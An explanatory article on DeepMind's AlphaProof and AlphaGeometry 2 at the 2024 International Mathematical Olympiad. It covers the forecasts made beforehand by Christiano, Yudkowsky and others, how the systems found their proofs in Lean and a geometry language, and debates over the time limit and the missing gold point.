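# AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

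## The olympiad and the forecasts made before 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its AI systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in mathematical proof for pre-university students. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Forecasters had been estimating since 2021 when an AI would win gold at the IMO and how likely that was, and at least one had stated in advance how much sooner he would expect powerful AI if it happened.

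### The contest

Seven countries took part in the first IMO, in Romania in 1959. More than 110 now take part, according to the IMO, and each sends up to six contestants under the age of 20. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers.

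Contestants write their proofs in natural language. Graders give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score on the six problems is 42. They give partial credit sparingly. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a contestant who finds the right number but cannot prove it gets at most one point. The organisers intend the problems to get harder in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, and the hard ones are 3 and 6.

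After the contest, the Jury, which consists of the team leaders, sets the medal cutoffs so that about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold. The gold cutoff varies with each year's paper. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

The exact gold threshold matters more for a machine than for a person. If an AI gets credit only for complete proofs, its score rises in steps of seven points, so it needs four problems to reach a threshold of 28 but five to reach 29. Epoch AI found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before July 2025, while the other seven required five. Medals are what Epoch AI calls a "fickle metric" for AI, because the threshold depends only on how the human contestants score, and people and machines find different problems hard.

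### Lean and the IMO Grand Challenge

Proofs written in prose need expert graders, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. Either a person or a program can write the Lean proof.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user types in the claim as a theorem, which becomes a goal to prove. The user then enters tactics, commands that each change or close a goal. One tactic rewrites the two numbers as 2m and 2n. Another gives m + n as half of their sum, which leaves the goal 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A tactic for routine algebra closes that goal. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the finished proof and rejects it if a step is missing.

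Someone also has to translate the problem itself into Lean, which is called formalization, and the proofs are laborious to write. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2025) found formal proofs available for only 6 of the 20 IMO problems in the test set of miniF2F, a standard benchmark.

De Moura (2019) announced the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that can win an IMO gold medal, in a thread of the same name on the Lean community's chat forum. The rules, which the organisers presented as a preliminary proposal, describe a "formal-to-formal" contest, in which the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. Lean's kernel must be able to check the proof within ten minutes, about the time a human judge spends on a contestant's solution. There is no partial credit. The AI has the same 4.5 hours as a contestant for each set of three problems.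 It may use unlimited computing power in that time but may not consult the internet. Its makers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the IMO, in a form that others can easily reproduce.

Not everyone in the Lean community thought a machine check could settle whether a solution deserved gold. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, wondered, not very seriously, whether human judges would then be unable to say why it did. The question had no practical importance yet. De Moura said in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* that if Lean had entered the 2020 olympiad, "we'd probably get a zero".

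XTX Markets, a trading firm, later put up 10 million dollars for an Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, half of it for the first publicly shared model to reach IMO gold, the Oxford Mathematical Institute reported. Unlike the Grand Challenge, the AIMO Prize is meant to be graded by people. Under its design principles, the AI reads problems in the form contestants see and writes proofs that a panel of experts can grade. Most of the forecasts below refer to the Grand Challenge, though several forecasters dropped its open-source condition.

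### The predictions of Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known forecast came out of a long written discussion in 2021 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about "takeoff speeds", or how abruptly AI will go from modest to overwhelming ability. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been at the IMO in 2008, expected fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects well before AI became overwhelmingly capable. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected more sudden jumps. In November 2021, in the comments under the published discussion, they looked for a question that would be settled soon and on which they would make different predictions. The events Yudkowsky named as likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, were too far off. An AI winning gold at the IMO was the nearest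 thing they found to an event likelier on Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving lacked a key technique, as Go programs had before DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. He wrote that he would not be surprised if AI started solving theorem-proving problems in 2023 and met the IMO challenge in 2024. Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the probability of one doing so by the end of 2025 at under 4%. When a reader mentioned that the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 8% for 2025, Yudkowsky thought this far too low and doubled it.

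Yudkowsky's and Christiano's numbers reflected a disagreement about how far ahead anyone can rule out an advance. Yudkowsky argued that sceptics who say "not in the next five years" are right in most years simply because any given advance arrives in only one year, and that they keep saying it until the advance is close. He thought such denials were reliable for about two years ahead. Christiano replied that the reliable range depends on how long and robust the trend behind the forecast is. He granted that theorem proving had little trend to go on because few people had invested in it.

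Christiano then went through the olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very good automated prover would have done. Gold looked possible in two of the ten years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold, so he raised his estimate before seeing any new AI result.

In February 2022, after OpenAI published work on a prover that could solve some competition problems, Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final version:

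- 8% that an AI built before the IMO would get gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the Grand Challenge;
- 4% that such an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years;
- perhaps 20% for bronze or silver, a figure to which he had given little thought.

Yudkowsky put the probability of gold at 16% or higher. He would not forecast the open-source condition, which he had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano did not care about it either. They staked no money on the question. Their statements differed slightly, since Christiano meant an AI that existed before the olympiad, while Yudkowsky had written of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

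The 4% forecast depended on which problem counted as the hardest. Christiano would have preferred to choose it after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. The rule picks problem 6 unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In those cases it picks problem 3. The rule reflects which problems Christiano expected to be hard for machines, so it can pick problem 3 even when more contestants solved it than problem 6.

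### What a gold would count for

Christiano proposed scoring the forecasts in bits. Whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability would gain the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16% and compared it with his own 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about 0.13 bit, which he rounded to an eighth.

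The lopsidedness is fair because the large gain goes with the unlikely event. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bit on average by his own estimate of 16%, and Christiano about 0.04 by his own estimate of 8%. One commenter described an equivalent wager in which each man starts with 1,000 units of play money and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Yudkowsky would end up with twice as much money as Christiano if there were a gold, and Christiano with about 1.08 times as much as Yudkowsky if there were not.

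It is less clear how onlookers should use the result. Christiano had at first written that if someone gave the two men equal weight, a gold should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, and no gold should give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. A commenter objected that this was far too strong because neither man had worked much on the question, and suggested factors nearer 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano defended the arithmetic, which follows if the two are competing experts whose weights change with their success. But he agreed that it was unreasonable as advice and moved it into a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of the world is right. The objection seems correct to that extent, because one bit is the right score for this question but a poor measure of how far to trust either man on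 the next one.

Christiano was more definite about how a gold would change his own beliefs. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to about 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which that change is very abrupt, from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than the steady growth of machine-learning systems does. He would also suspect that his error bars were generally too narrow. He expected to learn little about other matters, because theorem proving had attracted too little investment to test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, and the two men held similar views about which methods would work.

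A silver or bronze medal would not change any of this. Christiano had told Yudkowsky in November that a contestant can often solve three of the six problems more or less mechanically, and that three are usually enough for bronze. He would not be surprised if an AI solved 20 to 40% of the problems, given modest progress and a fairly serious effort. Yudkowsky had made no prediction about silver or bronze, so he could not be credited for either.

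Several readers doubted that gold was much better as a test. A former juror of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest with a reputation for being harder than the IMO, explained how a machine might win gold without general ability. The IMO Jury accepts problems that can be solved by long mechanical calculation, as long as the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours. That length is no obstacle to a computer. If a paper has two geometry problems, a program can score 14 points by turning each into a system of polynomial equations and solving it. The easiest combinatorics problem brings the total to 21, and the juror gave better than even odds that AI could solve such problems by 2024. One medium problem in algebra or number theory then brings it to 28, which is enough for gold in a year with a low cutoff. The juror thought a specialised system might score 35 on the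 2015 paper and still be nowhere near solving problem 6.

The juror concluded that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, by a ratio greater than Christiano's two to one. Another commenter thought the reverse, because a problem in the hardest slot might suit a machine. For example, Problem 3 of 2005, an inequality, has a one-line proof for a program with the right tactic. Christiano took both points seriously. He gave perhaps a 10% chance that an inequality of this kind would appear in the hardest slot during the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. That route alone gives a 5% chance of solving the hardest problem, which is more than the 4% he had forecast.

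Christiano had feared something like the juror's scenario himself. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, he recalled that his main worry had been a fairly traditional prover winning gold in a year when the threshold was 28 points or less. Such a prover would solve problems 1 and 4, the geometry problems, and certain standard types of equation and inequality, which he reckoned was enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. He had felt sure of a narrower claim, that machines would fail to solve hard combinatorics problems with no standard method, and a bet on gold tested that intuition only in part.

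### Other forecasts

The Metaculus forecast that provoked Yudkowsky had a median date of 2039. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had opened that March and, as its title indicates, excluded closed systems. One participant in the November exchange guessed that most forecasters had overlooked this restriction and would have named later dates had they noticed it.

The odds on Manifold were much higher from the start. Soon after the market opened in early 2022, one trader reported having pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader also complained that the bet would tie up funds for years, which is a reason to distrust the early prices. One reader commenting on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%.

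The most systematic forecast was among the most pessimistic about an AI gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields and some were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The superforecasters gave an AI gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts' estimate was close to Christiano's. By his scoring, a gold would put the experts 1.9 bits ahead of the superforecasters, almost twice what Yudkowsky stood to gain from Christiano.

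In early 2023 a user of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, bet Michael Vassar 500 dollars at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. Such a bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above one half. The terms resembled those of a Metaculus question but allowed closed systems, and the AI had to succeed on the most recent olympiad so that it could not have trained on the answers. The user also expected that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at any fundamental mental ability. Commenters replied that olympiad problems are short and certain to have a solution, and that a machine might master them while staying incompetent at most other things.

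## How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 found their proofs

AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems and solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the only geometry problem. In both systems, a neural network suggests steps and a rule-based program works out what they prove. People first translated each problem by hand into the formal language its system used.

### Training AlphaProof

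AlphaProof treats proving a statement in Lean as a single-player game. A position is the set of goals still to be proved, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when Lean accepts the proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the system as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero could generate its own games by playing against itself, but AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, and few existed in Lean.

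DeepMind's researchers trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problem statements from English into Lean. They gave it about one million problems and had it translate each in many ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The problems did not need to come with solutions. The translations did not need to be faithful either, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving.

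The network learned the basics of Lean before it started practising. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser, describes training the network first on mathematics and code, then on about 200,000 proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Given a position in a proof, the network proposes tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are.

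A tree search uses both outputs. AlphaProof tries several of the proposed tactics, Lean computes which goals each one leaves, and the search branches again, favouring the branches that look easiest to finish. A tactic, unlike a chess move, can split one goal into several that all need proof. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an induction step. AlphaProof rates such a split by its hardest goal, because the whole proof fails if that goal can't be proved.

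The network trains on each proof or disproof that Lean accepts, which makes it better at proposing tactics that work and lets it solve harder problems. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, described this loop at a press briefing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). The developers allowed only a short search per problem at first, to avoid wasting effort on hopeless ones, and lengthened it as the network improved. Training ran for weeks before the olympiad and covered millions of problems.

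### Training on the contest problem itself

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also used test-time reinforcement learning, which is further training on variants of the problem to be solved. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can generate millions of variants of one problem. Some are simpler than the original, some more general and some only loosely related, according to the news article *DeepMind's latest* (2025). AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and trains on its successes, which adapts its network to the original problem. During the olympiad, this training continued until AlphaProof found a full solution.

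AlphaProof took minutes to solve one of its three problems and up to three days for the others. DeepMind did not say in its announcement how much hardware it used, so these times don't show how much computing the proofs required. Luigi Massacci, one of the Lean experts who advised the project, wrote on the Lean community's forum that Google can do far more computation than a mathematician with a laptop in the same number of hours.

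Jason Rute, who followed the field closely, considered the main loop of translated problems, search and reinforcement learning to be the standard approach, carried out with unusual care and computing power. He discussed it in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that AlphaProof team member Eric Wieser opened in 2024. After watching a talk by DeepMind's David Silver, Rute concluded that the newer ideas all used language models to translate the problems, generate variants and propose answers.

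### Problem 6 and the answer 2

AlphaProof needed proposed answers because Lean can only check the proof of a definite statement, while many olympiad problems ask the contestant to find something. Problem 6, which only five contestants solved, is an example. It concerns functions f that take a rational number and return one. In the wording given by Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, such a function is "aquaesulian" if, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

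- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to show that there is a whole number c such that, for every aquaesulian function f, the sum f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies. They also had to find the smallest such c.

The function f(x) = x satisfies both equations and gives only one value of f(r) + f(−r), which is 0. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, gives two values. It is aquaesulian because the first equation holds whenever the fractional part of x is at least that of y, and the second holds otherwise. If r is whole, f(r) + f(−r) is 0. If r is not whole, the sum is −2. For example, when r is 1/2, the two terms are −1/2 and −3/2. So c must be at least 2. The hard part is to prove that no aquaesulian function gives a third value.

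A person would usually begin with general facts about f. Setting y = x turns both equations into f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). So f never takes the same value twice, because if f(a) = f(b), then putting x = a and y = b into either equation gives a = b. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x, so f has an inverse and f(−r) = −f⁻¹(r). The remaining step is to show that f(r) − f⁻¹(r) takes at most one value other than 0, and no standard technique does that.

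AlphaProof instead worked through a very long series of cases and proved no general facts about f, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO* (2025), an outside analysis on the Lemmata blog that called the solution "a complete grind". The "or" in the definition gives a solver many possibilities to track, which is tiring for a person but may suit a formal prover.

DeepMind's published theorem for Problem 6 states that 2 is the least integer c such that, for every aquaesulian function f, the set of values f(r) + f(−r) is finite and has at most c members. The finiteness condition is needed because Lean's counting function returns 0 for an infinite set. Because the 2 appears in the statement, several readers objected that AlphaProof had been given the answer and only had to prove it, which would have removed part of the problem.

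The objection was mistaken. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Floris van Doorn asked on the forum whether AlphaProof had received a statement with a blank where the answer belonged. Wieser confirmed that it had, with safeguards against filling the blank with the wrong type of object. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician in the thread, also said that AlphaProof had done the "hard mode" version, and that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

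The method became clearer in November 2025, when a reader quoted a passage from the Nature paper in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). For Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, the team gave the public model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, a few hand-written examples and asked it for hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof could quickly rule out many wrong candidates with simple counterexamples, and then tried to prove the rest. The published theorem has a 2 in it because AlphaProof managed to prove that candidate.

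A weaker version of the objection is that a contestant gets one answer, while AlphaProof could test hundreds. This advantage probably mattered little for Problem 6, where the answer is 2 and any sensible list of small numbers would include it, or for Problem 2, where the obvious guess is correct.

The right answer was also among the candidates for Problem 5, but AlphaProof could not prove it. The problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to guarantee that it crosses a grid with hidden monsters. DeepMind's staff reportedly needed more than a day just to state it in Lean. Wieser pointed out that simulating such a game may suggest a strategy, but a proof has to deal with everything the opponent could do. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, later wrote Lean proofs of both combinatorics problems that AlphaProof had missed. His proof of Problem 5 was longer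 than any earlier olympiad solution in the two main Lean collections, and his proof of Problem 3 was longer still. AlphaProof's failures therefore reflect the difficulty of writing combinatorics in Lean as well as the difficulty of the ideas.

### What the Lean experts saw

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a equals a constant g for all large enough n. The only solution is a = b = 1. The proof uses the number ab + 1, which divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for infinitely many n and therefore divides g. For infinitely many other n, both aⁿ and bⁿ leave remainder 1 on division by ab + 1, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

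AlphaProof found this trick, and its argument largely matches one of the official solutions, though in an unusual order. It first proved that a and b must be 1 if ab + 1 divides g, and then that ab + 1 does divide g. The Lemmata analysis suggests that the problem needs little beyond this trick. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general language model from 2025, failed in about a dozen attempts but wrote a valid proof when given ab + 1 as a hint.

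The Lean code was much stranger than the mathematics. Van Doorn called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial because its goal is identical to its hypothesis. Elsewhere, AlphaProof added symbols that have no effect to a simple expression. Human experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published proofs.

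None of this makes the proofs less valid, and van Doorn thought a contestant who wrote such a proof would probably get full marks. The most likely explanation is that AlphaProof had no reason to avoid pointless steps. One forum member compared them to the aimless moves AlphaGo made when it was already winning. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the odd syntax as a sign that the system had learned more from practising against Lean than from reading human proofs. More speculatively, Myers suggested that useless steps might give the network extra computation before a difficult one.

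### How AlphaGeometry 2 works

AlphaGeometry 2 uses its own small language, not Lean, for statements about points, such as "AB = CD" or "these four points lie on a circle". The first AlphaGeometry had nine types of statement, enough to express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe raising this to 88% by adding points that move, points that must satisfy three or more conditions at once, and linear equations between angles or lengths. Problem 4 of 2024 contains such an equation, so the first system could not have expressed it. The remaining 12% of problems involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points.

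The symbolic engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules until it can derive nothing more. One part looks for patterns such as similar triangles, and another solves linear equations between angles and between the logarithms of lengths. The first engine tried its rules on every combination of points, whereas the new one finds similar triangles by computing a code for each triangle's shape and matching those with the same code. This change and faster software cut the average running time on 25 IMO problems from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

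For many olympiad problems, no such engine can find a proof until someone adds a point or line to the diagram. A language model learned to suggest these auxiliary constructions by training on about 300 million synthetic theorems. A program generates the theorems without using human problems. It draws a random diagram, lets the engine derive everything it can, and traces each derived fact back to the points its proof needs. Points that do not appear in the fact's statement become examples of useful auxiliary constructions. Half of AlphaGeometry 2's training proofs contain such points, compared with 9% for the first system.

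To solve a problem, the language model proposes one or more extra points and the engine runs again. The model receives a list of what the engine has already derived, what would follow if the goal were true, and what merely looks true in the diagram. Several tree searches run in parallel, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide. If an attempt fails, the engine saves any new facts about the original diagram in a database that all the searches share. All the searches stop when one of them solves the problem.

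Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which became 50 after they split some in two.

| Solver | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| New symbolic engine alone | 16 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 42 |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, only about one more than the average gold medallist. But it could attempt only 44, because its formal language could not express the other six.

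### Problem 4 and the point E

Problem 4 starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. Its incircle, the circle that touches all three sides, has centre I. X is the point on BC, other than C, from which a line parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, from which a line parallel to AB touches it. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

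The difficulty is that midpoints and incircle centres have little to do with each other, so contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI with ∠AEB = 90°. The midpoint L is then the same distance from A, B and E, because it is the midpoint of the longest side of a right-angled triangle. This connects L to the incircle:

1. Triangles ALE and IPC are similar. In each, two equal sides meet at an angle equal to ∠ABC (PI = PC is a standard fact about the incircle). So AL/PC = AE/IC.
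2. Triangles AEI and CIX are similar, because each has a right angle and an angle of half ∠ACB. So AE/IC = AI/CX.
3. Together these give AL/PC = AI/CX. The angles LAI and PCX are both half of ∠BAC, so triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.

The same argument with B and C exchanged gives ∠AIK = ∠BYP. Adding the two results shows that ∠KIL equals the sum of the angles at X and Y in triangle XYP. The third angle of that triangle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

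AlphaGeometry 2 found a proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. Its own proof used the point E in both halves, along with additional similar triangles such as ABE and YBI.

### How much the learned part mattered

The step from 16 problems to 42 shows that auxiliary points are essential, but not that a neural network has to choose them. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tested this on 30 older IMO problems, using their own fast engine and no neural network. The engine alone solved 15. With randomly chosen extra points it solved 25, the number originally reported for the first AlphaGeometry, and with points chosen by simple rules it solved 28. The rules favour points that lie on several lines or circles at once, such as a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. Duan and colleagues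 also found that one of the first AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong because it assumed without proof that three points lay on a line, so its engine evidently did not offer the same guarantee as Lean's kernel.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 of these problems, but most of them are fairly easy by olympiad standards. On a harder set of 409 problems, random points solved 53% and the rules solved 70%. Of the 43 problems in the second-hardest group, random points solved three and the rules solved seven. Duan and colleagues ran the first AlphaGeometry on this set but not AlphaGeometry 2, so it is unclear how much a better-trained network would outperform random points and the rules on the hardest problems.

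Other results suggest that the search matters at least as much as the quality of any single suggestion. Of the 26 problems that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve only with extra points, its language models solved two when they gave just their most likely suggestion, without a search tree. With 32 varied suggestions, they solved nine.

The huge synthetic training set was not essential either. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 geometry examples. It started from a general language model that could already reason about mathematics. The model could propose intermediate claims as well as points, in up to 200 exchanges with the engine. Without the intermediate claims, the system solved 35 problems.

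Duan and colleagues also solved Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad with their rules, in under 20 seconds on ordinary processors. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore probably scored its seven points more because of a fast engine and a language that could express the problem than because of anything its network had learned from 300 million theorems.

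## The 28 points of July 2024 and what they did to the forecasts

Before the olympiad, DeepMind arranged for two mathematicians to mark any proofs its systems found. They were Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had won IMO gold as a student, and Joseph Myers, the chair of the problem selection committee, who had won it twice. They applied the IMO's rules for awarding points and gave all four solutions full marks. The problems' subjects and AlphaProof's times below come from Hubert and colleagues, and the time for Problem 4 comes from Google DeepMind.

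| Problem | Subject | System | Result | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Unsolved | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Unsolved | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved | 2–3 days | 7 |

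The total of 28 is at the top of the silver range. Gold started at 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

### The time limit

DeepMind called the result "silver-medal standard". Three minutes after Eric Wieser posted the news on the Lean forum, Kevin Buzzard asked, with a smiley, whether you can claim a silver medal if one of the problems took you three days. He added that the students would have solved far more with that much time. Wieser replied that there were probably other requirements, such as being human and under 20, and that Google was 25. Buzzard also congratulated the team and thought the result was far better than anything before it.

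Gowers agreed about the time, writing that contestants with that much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems*). He also thought the result was well beyond what earlier theorem provers could do, and expected the times to come down as the systems became more efficient.

DeepMind had announced that one problem took minutes and the others up to three days, but gave a specific time only for Problem 4. So for more than a year it was unclear whether AlphaProof had also solved one of its three problems quickly, and how much of the score depended on exceeding the human time limit. Hubert and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Problems 1, 2 and 6 each took two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. The problem solved in minutes was therefore Problem 4, the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved nothing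 within the 4.5 hours that contestants have for three problems. Under that limit, the same run would have scored 7 points, which is not enough for any medal.

AlphaProof was slow even on Problem 1, which most contestants solved. The problem asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. The answer is the even integers. If α = 2m for an integer m, the sum is mn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Odd integers fail at n = 2, where the sum is 3α, an odd number. The rest of the proof rules out non-integers.

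The creator of at least one prediction market, Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)*, did not count the result as a medal and resolved the question as "no" for 2024. The time the AI took may have been the reason. The question also required the AI's makers to finish training it before the olympiad, but AlphaProof was still training on variants of the problems during the contest.

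Some commentators thought the time objection weak because DeepMind could have spread the work over more machines. The IMO Grand Challenge would have allowed this, since it limits hours but not computing power. Figures from Hubert and colleagues make the idea plausible. They tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems. It solved 44% with a search equivalent to 12 hours per problem on one TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, and 58% with test-time reinforcement learning equivalent to 500 days per problem on one TPU. If that training could be divided perfectly, about 2,700 chips could do it in 4.5 hours, and AlphaProof's main training had used the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days. But the division can't be perfect, because the network has to learn from some proofs before it can do better on the next ones. AlphaProof might have solved more problems within the time limit on a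 larger cluster, but the only points it is known to have earned within the limit are the seven for Problem 4.

### Formalization by hand

Contestants read the problems in ordinary language, but people had translated them into Lean for AlphaProof. DeepMind had consulted Gowers and Myers about this beforehand. According to Hubert and colleagues, the two judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements, not whether it could translate the problems under contest conditions. Hubert and colleagues also compare the formalization to the translations contestants receive in their own languages.

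Formalizing a problem in Lean is more like translating it into another language for some problems than for others. For Problem 5, the Lean experts had to decide what kind of mathematical object a snail's strategy is, which someone translating the problem into French would not have to do. Their work could not have raised the score, because AlphaProof did not solve that problem.

AlphaProof probably didn't need people to formalize the three problems it solved. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly. In tests before the olympiad, the model's first attempt was correct for 60% of 50 representative IMO problems, with rates of 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. At those rates, someone would still have had to check the translations, because Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement matches the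 original problem.

As further precautions, DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the problems came out, and it required AlphaProof to find the answers itself. This was hard on Problem 6, where AlphaProof started with 500 candidate answers and could refute only 7% of the wrong ones in ten minutes each.

The objection about time is therefore much stronger than the one about hand formalization. A strict time limit would have removed 21 of the 28 points, whereas formalizing the problems by hand made the result somewhat less independent of people but probably did not change the score.

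### One point short of gold

The missing point is a poor measure of how far AlphaProof was from gold. A contestant can reach the required 29 points with four complete solutions and one point for a useful start on a fifth problem. According to Thomas Hubert, AlphaProof seemed close to an intermediate result on Problem 3 that might have earned a point, so DeepMind's team let it run for an extra day, without success. That point would have changed the headline from silver to gold, although the system would have been hardly any better at mathematics.

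The gold threshold also varies from year to year, and 28 points are sometimes enough. Christiano had already allowed for this when he estimated that a specialised prover would succeed in 10 to 20% of years. In his 2025 comment on Manifold, he called the mix of problems he had thought such a prover might solve "a pretty good match" for what happened in 2024.

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's article, thought AlphaProof had been somewhat unlucky with the 2024 paper. Eight of the last ten olympiads had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two as hard as Problems 3 and 5. With one fewer hard combinatorics problem, AlphaProof would have had a better chance of solving a fifth problem. This is a reason not to treat the 28 points or the narrow miss as a precise measure of ability.

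### Which problem was the hardest?

AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but this did not fulfil the forecast to which Christiano had given a 4% chance. That forecast was about the hardest problem, and he had chosen in advance how to identify it. Under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Problem 3 replaces Problem 6 as the hardest if "problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra". The 2024 paper meets this condition, so the hardest problem was Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve.

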